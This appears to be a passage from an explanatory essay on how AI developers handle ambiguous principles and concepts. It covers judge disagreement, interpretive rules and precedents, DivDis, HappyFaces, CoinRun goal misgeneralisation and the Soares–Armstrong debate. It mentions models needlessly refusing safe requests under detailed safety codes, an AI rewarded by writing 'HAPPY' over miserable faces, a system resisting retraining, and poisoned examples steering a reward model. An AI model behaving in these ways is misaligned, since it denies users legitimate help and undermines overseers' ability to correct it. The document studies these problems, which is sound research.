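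These figures are still only a proxy for how often the text is at fault, because the researchers read examples and did not classify every failure. Some examples are convincing, such as the conflict between the principle "assume best intentions", which favours answering a risky question that may have a legitimate research use, and the safety rules, which favour refusing it. In a weaker example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the document includes an instruction to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The researchers see a tension between principles, but the models may have failed to follow a clear one. Zhang and colleagues also concede in their public summary that differences in training, and not just gaps in the text, could explain why models diverge.

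The judges were inconsistent too. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% of 5,000 responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so with about 36%. Any two judges agreed on about 72% of responses on average, but with these rates of fault-finding they would agree on about 52% by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was therefore

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42,

where 1 would be perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. For o3 this was acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories was itself a failure of accuracy. The rule about factual accuracy doesn't settle whether an omission counts.

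Written principles also don't determine how to combine them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) used lists of principles to predict which of two answers people preferred. A language model that read the whole list agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time, when chance agreement would be 50%. Refining principles can make the verdicts drawn from them more consistent without making them much more accurate. In this study, it raised agreement to 78% but increased the language model's accuracy by only about one point, to 65.5%.

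### Interpretive rules and precedents

Courts have long limited such disagreement by following earlier decisions and shared rules for reading a text. Researchers have tried both methods with language models.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which five open models judged whether real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed on more than half of the conversations. The researchers then had all five models interpret a rule using the same strategy, chosen from twelve based on legal practice, such as reading the rule narrowly or according to its broad purpose. For the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest when the models were given no strategy. The strategies that reduced disagreement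 varied by rule, and only a few did so for "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

They also had a model rewrite five other disputed rules. They measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of interpreters who give each verdict. Twelve interpreters who split six to six have an entropy of 1, and a single dissenter among twelve gives 0.41. These are the averages over 5,000 conversations, with the rules abridged:

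| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Don't infringe on them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
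| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Seven people checked whether the rewriting had changed the meaning, and most saw no substantial change in these versions. Their judgment is hard to accept for the first three, which replace a duty to do something with a duty to avoid something. A reply about a pasta recipe doesn't oppose torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it clearly doesn't condone torture. Agreement probably rose partly because the new rule requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge some change of meaning in the torture rule, although their discussion gives the two wordings the opposite way round from their list. They also say that interpreters can agree on a reading that the rule's author didn't intend.

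A drafter may want to keep some ambiguity so that a rule can adapt to new technology. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) measures ambiguity by having a varied group judge whether a policy permits each of a set of difficult cases. If a share *x* says yes, the disagreement on that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 1 for an even split and 0.36 when 90% agree. The policy's score is the average over all the cases. The method can detect ambiguity in rules that sound decisive, which models often miss when asked directly how ambiguous a text is. In two large public discussions, vaguer statements did not attract broader support, so vagueness may be less useful for compromise than drafters hope. However, most of the judgements came from simulated people, and the researchers have compared these with real people's judgements in only one policy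 area.

Precedents fix the verdict on particular cases and leave the rule's wording alone. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) describes how past decisions accumulate around a disputed phrase until a judge can locate a new case among them. To test this with models, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, gave three of them either a long code of safety rules or a short general principle with illustrative cases. These are the shares of plainly harmful requests that the models went on to answer:

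| Model | No safety text | Detailed code | Short principle with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.64% | 2.56% | 0.32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.28% | 0.64% | 0% |
| Deepthought 8B | 6.22% | 1.61% | 0.32% |

The cases did better each time, but the benchmark has only 313 requests, so 2.56% is eight requests and 0.32% is one. The detailed code also made all three models less helpful with safe requests. The researchers suspect that the code made models fixate on alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company. The text with cases was also shorter, so some of the benefit may come from brevity.

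Training on cases had mixed effects on needless refusals. After ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning that used cases, Llama 3 8B answered 85.2% of safe questions that sounded alarming, down from 88.0%. A reinforcement learning method that also penalised straying far from the original model raised the share to 89.1%. On Deepthought, the same method raised the share from 88.8% to 91.2%. These are small gains on small, old models, and the training method seems to matter at least as much as the cases.

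A bad precedent can also lead to mistakes in later decisions. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) describes how operators can check for this when a model uses similar past cases to decide requests such as refund claims. The operator changes the recorded outcomes of those cases, or swaps in cases with different facts, and sees whether the decision changes. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends finding where a document needs a precedent by having models from different companies apply it to real conversations and looking at where they disagree. Models from one company may share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that the text is clear.

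A developer could write the two consent cases into a specification as precedents, with the reliable scheduler on one side and the companion that says it would be lonely on the other. They would help decide many similar cases. The warm assistant that never sends a manipulative message falls between them, so its users' consent would remain in doubt until someone ruled on it.

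## Keeping several extensions of a concept open

An assistant may face an unclear case of consent before anyone has ruled on it. Ordinary training leaves it with only one of the rules that fit its examples. A popular plan is to keep several of these rules, look for new cases on which they disagree, and then either ask a person for the right verdict or act in a way that all the rules allow. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's work on concept extrapolation uses this plan. It has succeeded in small demonstrations with pictures and a video game, but every step is harder for harm and consent.

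### Training heads to differ

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) turned the plan into an algorithm called DivDis. In their running example, the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand. A rule based on the animal and a rule based on the background both classify every training picture correctly. The label of a single picture of a cow in a desert would show which rule is right.

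DivDis needs a labelled set like this one and an unlabelled set in which the features don't always go together. It trains one neural network with a shared body and several small output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Training makes this total as small as possible:

Σ *L*(*f*ᵢ) + λ₁ Σ *I*(*f*ᵢ, *f*ⱼ) + λ₂ Σ *R*(*f*ᵢ).

Here *f*ᵢ is head *i*, and *L* is its average loss on the labelled examples, so every head has to fit them. *I* is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled cases, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. *R* penalises a head that gives nearly the same answer to everything, and the λs set how much each term counts. If *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of unlabelled cases on which the first head answers *a* and the second answers *b*, then

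*I* = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) · log₂[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) · *p*(*b*))].

Take the harm detector whose training messages were all either hostile and harmful or polite and harmless. Let the unlabelled messages contain equal numbers of all four combinations, including polite threats and friendly insults. If both heads flag hostile wording, they always match, and

*I* = 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit.

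If one head flags hostile wording and the other flags harm, each pair of answers occurs a quarter of the time, and

*I* = 4 × 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.25) = 0.

Training therefore pushes the heads towards the second arrangement. Rewarding disagreement would not work as well, because a head could then give the opposite of the other head's answer on every unlabelled message. Its answers would still depend on hostile wording, and its mutual information with the other head would again be 1 bit.

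To choose a head, the program ranks the unlabelled cases by how much the heads' predictions differ. A person labels the top few, and the program keeps the head that got the most right. For the harm detector, labelling one polite threat could be enough to decide between the heads.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird pictures, using a training set in which every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land. They scored each method by its accuracy on its worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis scored 82.4%, while a pair of models trained in the ordinary way scored 34.8%. Using labels to choose the better of two ordinary models raised the ordinary score only to 36.0%, so the benefit came mainly from making the heads' predictions differ. DivDis also reached 90.4% on tumour images from a hospital absent from the training data, compared with 86.7% for the next-best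 method.

DivDis did less well on a set of celebrity faces, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. A rival method reached 81.1% when tuned with labels for the misleading feature, but only 40.6% without them. DivDis seems most useful when nobody has identified the misleading feature in advance.

### Happy faces with the wrong caption

In 2022 Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, published HappyFaces, a benchmark for this kind of task. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it. In the labelled set the word always matches the face, while the unlabelled set can contain all four combinations. A program has to produce one classifier for the expression and one for the text, with no labels for the mismatched images. Either classifier could be the right one, since a developer might have wanted to detect emotions or to read captions.

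In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Armstrong explains the worry behind the benchmark. An AI system rewarded for images labelled "happy" might gain the ability to change the text on the images, and could then get the reward by writing "HAPPY" over miserable people.

The benchmark's scoring depends on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict. One score is the lowest mix rate at which a program's performance exceeds 0.9, and the other is its average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%. A program can reach 0.75 without recognising faces, because two classifiers that both read the text would get all of the words and half of the faces right. Aligned AI reported 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and an average of 0.903, using methods it had not yet published.

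Low mix rates are hard for DivDis, and its formula shows why. At a mix rate of 10%, a perfect expression classifier and a perfect text classifier agree on 90% of the images, so

*I* = 0.9 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits.

Each head labels half the images as happy, so the penalty can reach zero only if the heads agree on exactly half of the images. Training therefore also pushes them to disagree about ordinary images, whose labels were never in doubt.

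In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied how often the features matched in the unlabelled data. Accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower than at the best mix. DivDis did best when the features were unrelated, while a similar method that rewards outright disagreement did best when they always conflicted. A developer choosing between the methods would need to know roughly how often the features conflict in the unlabelled data.

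### The coin and the wall

CoinRun is a simple platform game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges monsters and lava, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. Researchers trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and head for the right-hand wall, though they could still jump as well as before. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

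Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct an agent that had learned the wrong goal in the game *CoinRun*, using Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). After ordinary training, the agent explored 50 levels where the coin was placed at random and it received no rewards. ACE compared images from these levels with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, and produced two candidate goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent pursued the average of the two. In another version, a person could look at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and pick the coin. The agent then trained on that goal for 100,000 more steps, using its own estimate of the reward.

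| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row matters because an agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident. The standard agent scored only 3.6 points above that row, probably because it was better at avoiding monsters. The agents' behaviour is also good evidence that ACE changed the goal. In one level, both agents jumped over the coin, but the ACE agent went back for it while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

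The numbers are harder to interpret than the behaviour. Unlike the standard agent, the best agent had extra training on the new kind of level, so practice may explain part of its lead. The researchers gave no score for an agent trained on those levels with the true reward, so it's unclear how many of the remaining 28% of levels were too difficult. They also called ACE "proprietary" and did not disclose how it finds its candidates. Without knowing that, a reader can't tell whether it would find the right goal in a different game.

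*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler idea in the same game. The agent kept a single goal but asked an expert agent what to do next whenever it was unsure. This improved its results, but asking at random moments worked better. When the agent asked because it was unsure, it was mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin.

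The agent's internal representation apparently left out the coin, so the agent could hardly notice when the coin was in an odd place. To test this, the researchers trained two programs on the new levels to decide when to ask. The program given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent.

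Even a model that represents the relevant feature may not request labels for the cases where it needs them. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model which has learned a spurious feature can be highly confident about the cases it gets wrong. A detector that relies on hostile wording would confidently classify a polite threat as harmless, and would never request a label for it. This is a good reason to compare several rules instead of relying on the uncertainty of one.

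### Later work, including language models

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, applied a version of the plan to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. They attached 100 heads to a model with 2 billion parameters. Nothing in the training forces these heads apart, but each includes a different fixed random network, which tends to keep them different. A few labelled examples from a new user or task then set the weight of each head:

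*w*ₖ = exp(−*e*ₖ) / Σ exp(−*e*ⱼ),

where *e*ₖ is the number of examples that head *k* got wrong. Three heads with 0, 1 and 3 errors would get weights of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. A head with one error still counts, so one bad label can't eliminate the right rule.

The researchers tried this on pairs of answers in which people had picked the more helpful or the more harmless one. The table shows how often the model agreed with people:

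| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| All heads weighted equally | 66.3% | 50.9% |
| Reweighted for helpfulness | 68.4% | 51.2% |
| Reweighted for harmlessness | 64.2% | 57.7% |
| Retrained on harmlessness | 32.1% | 73.3% |

Reweighting was much gentler than retraining but achieved much less on harmlessness. On the safety questions of a standard test, the original single-head model scored 92.2%. The reweighted heads scored 85.1% with one example and needed ten to reach 92.4%. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, reweighting did no better than equal weights. The researchers suspect that no head or mixture of heads had learned what the new comments required.

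A developer could also look for competing rules by asking a language model the same question many times. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this with programming tasks whose descriptions left something out. The models' programs were inconsistent 2.79 times as often with these descriptions as with complete ones. But for many of the incomplete descriptions, the models used the same interpretation every time, so their answers didn't reveal the ambiguity.

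Other researchers have worked on the goals of robots and game-playing agents. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot estimates which features a person's demonstrations left open and asks about those in plain language. This seems more informative than asking about one case at a time. If the robot asks whether it matters how close it carries a cup to a laptop, the answer covers every route it might take. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead concentrates training on situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result, which tend to be those where a wrong goal leads to much worse results. This method assumes that developers can train the agent in such situations and that the reward there is reliable.

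*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether developers could predict an agent's goal from how they trained it. The study covers over 100 training procedures and over 250 unfamiliar environments. Developers could use good predictions to decide where to look for disagreements. Nobody seems to have tested the whole plan on judgements of consent.

### What the plan needs from the data

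The plan first requires cases in which the features don't all occur together. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves that if a misleading feature varies in the same way in every training environment, even unlimited data may not reveal the intended feature. A few very different environments can help more than many similar ones.

A platform can probably find useful cases for harm, such as polite threats and friendly insults, in its own traffic. Cases for consent are harder to find, because older software logs contain no approvals that users gave out of attachment to the software, and logs tend to record that a user clicked "yes" but not whether she felt free to refuse. Developers can invent cases, but only for distinctions they have already thought of.

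The unlabelled cases also affect which rules a program considers. In Armstrong's example, each labelled image shows either two zeros or two ones, with one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit also predicts the label, so there are hundreds of possible rules. If the unlabelled images include a zero above a one, the useful division is between top and bottom. If they include digits whose left and right halves differ, the useful division is between left and right. Similarly, a harm detector whose unlabelled cases are all customer complaints might learn to separate harm from rudeness without ever learning to separate physical injury from humiliation.

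The intended rule must also be among the candidates. Benoit and colleagues point out that if it is missing, careful choosing cannot recover it. They prove that even a large set of very different rules may contain none that beats guessing. The earlier harm detector example shows how this can happen. Of its three unintended rules, one flagged hostile wording, one flagged messages that were both hostile and harmful, and one flagged messages that were either. Given one polite threat and one friendly insult, any two of these rules agree on at most one message, yet none classifies more than one correctly.

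Adding more heads didn't help in these experiments. On the waterbird pictures, going from two heads to five left DivDis at about 50% when it used the second-best network tested. The choice of network mattered much more, with gaps of 10 to 20 points between the best and the second-best. This is some reason for optimism about language models. They learn from a great deal of human writing about pressure, trickery and regret, so they are more likely to have a usable representation of voluntary choice than the CoinRun agent was to have one of a coin.

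### What it needs from people

One human answer was enough in CoinRun because only two candidates were left. But when *k* yes-or-no features always agree in the training examples, 2^*k* − 2 combinations are left open, and each needs its own answer if nothing else is known about the rule. That is 2 questions for two features, 30 for five and 1,022 for ten. Assuming a fairly simple rule reduces the number a lot, but the assumption may be wrong for harm, where an exception can depend on several facts at once.

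Real disagreements are numerous too. After removing near-duplicates from their value conflicts, Zhang and colleagues still had 43,960 requests on which twelve language models disagreed strongly. A person who spent five minutes ruling on each would need about 3,700 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work.

Acting cautiously avoids some of the questions, at a price. Suppose a detector has five heads and blocks any message that at least one of them flags. If each head wrongly flags 4% of harmless messages, and their mistakes are independent, the detector blocks

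1 − 0.96⁵ ≈ 18%

of harmless messages. Caution was cheap in CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then go to the wall. A surgeon can't half operate on a patient whose consent is in doubt, and waiting may harm her as well.

The plan also assumes that the person who answers knows the right answer. Anyone can recognise a cow in a desert, but people can disagree about whether a message is harmful. If 60% would call it harmful and 40% would not, a randomly chosen annotator has a 40% chance of selecting the minority's rule. A majority vote of 15 annotators would still select it about 21% of the time. A larger panel would reliably find the majority's view, but that may not be the standard the developer should use.

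Sometimes the person labelling the examples lacks the facts needed to tell two concepts apart. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model that learns from an engineer's judgements of whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the model may learn either to identify correct code or to predict what the engineer would say. The two differ only on flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, so the engineer's answers can't show which one the model has learned.

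In questions of consent, the obvious person to ask may be the one whose judgement is in doubt, like the user who has grown attached to her AI companion. Lee and colleagues warn that someone could also deliberately supply examples that steer their reward model towards harmful preferences.

### Is there one right extension?

Armstrong doesn't think every concept has a single correct extension. In the AXRP interview, he says the old idea of temperature has at least two descendants, the quantity in physics and the feeling of being hot or cold. Neither replaced the other. The same approach may sometimes work for harm and consent. A hospital can record separately whether a patient signed a form and whether she understood it, instead of asking which is "real" consent. It still has to decide what it requires before an operation.

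When a system has to act on several extensions at once, Armstrong suggests combining them conservatively, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose an assistant doesn't know whether a patient's welfare means a longer life or more comfort. One treatment scores 9 for length and 1 for comfort, and another scores 4 for each. Adding the scores puts the first treatment ahead, 10 to 8, but adding their natural logarithms puts the second ahead, by about 2.8 to 2.2, because logarithms penalise a very low score on either measure. Armstrong calls this method a placeholder.

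Filan's main objection is that two extensions can fit the same data and still be exact opposites. For example, the record of Bitcoin transactions gets longer nearly every day, which puts the world in a state that no training data covered. The data don't rule out that someone who has always wanted a high bank balance will want a low one once the record passes a certain length. No compromise satisfies both preferences, and averaging them gives indifference to the balance.

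Armstrong replies that nothing in people's behaviour suggests such reversals, and that strange extensions should cancel out, since for every rule that reverses a value there is another that doubles it. The second reply doesn't quite work, because the average depends on which strange rules someone includes and how much weight each gets. If the ordinary value is 1, averaging it with a reversed value of −1 and a doubled value of 2 gives 0.67, while replacing the doubled value with a tripled one gives 1.

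His first reply is better. He compares the problem to induction, where everyone has to assume that some patterns are more likely to continue than others, and he would favour extensions that are simple and that fit people's views about how their own values should behave. This is reasonable, but it means that assumptions made before the program compares any rules largely determine which extensions it favours. To extend consent to AI companions, for example, the program already has to treat dependence as relevant and the date as irrelevant.

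Armstrong also rejects the assumption that his approach depends on human answers. He calls asking people a "stopgap" for current systems and thinks that making sure the candidates include the right extension is harder than choosing it. The experiments by Benoit and colleagues support him on that point. But for disputed cases of harm, choosing may be just as hard, because people can see all the candidates and still disagree.

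### Does the plan miss the hard part?

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more basic criticism in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). He expects that at some point an AI system's abilities will start to work in many new areas but its good behaviour won't carry over, which he calls a "sharp left turn". He thinks the hard problem is getting such a system to pursue any chosen concept at all. He counts asking for labels on ambiguous data among the "shallow alignment ideas that are worth implementing", but doesn't think it addresses that problem.

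His colleague Rob Bensinger added that making an image classifier more cautious has little in common with making a very capable AI system safe, and that calling both "alignment" could create a false sense of progress. He thought understanding what happens inside such systems was more urgent.

Gorman agreed that the problem for very capable systems differs in more than scale from the one for image classifiers. She argued that researchers still need a smaller version to study now, and hoped that some of the methods would carry over. Armstrong replied that he wants a system's goals to change along with its picture of the world, so that an increase in ability immediately brings a change in alignment. He also argued that the ambiguous images offer a new way to see inside a system, because they show which goals it is comparing.

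The images show less than he suggests. Someone who picks the CoinRun image with the coin can't tell whether that candidate goal responds to coins or to anything small and yellow. More images could distinguish the two, but someone would first have to suspect the difference.

Soares is right that finding the intended rule and making a system follow it are separate problems. ACE's success in CoinRun depended on the researchers being able to retrain the agent on the chosen goal, which they could not freely do with a system that resisted retraining. His criticism has much less force for a harm detector, because the operator can switch to the chosen head and the difficulty is knowing which head to choose.
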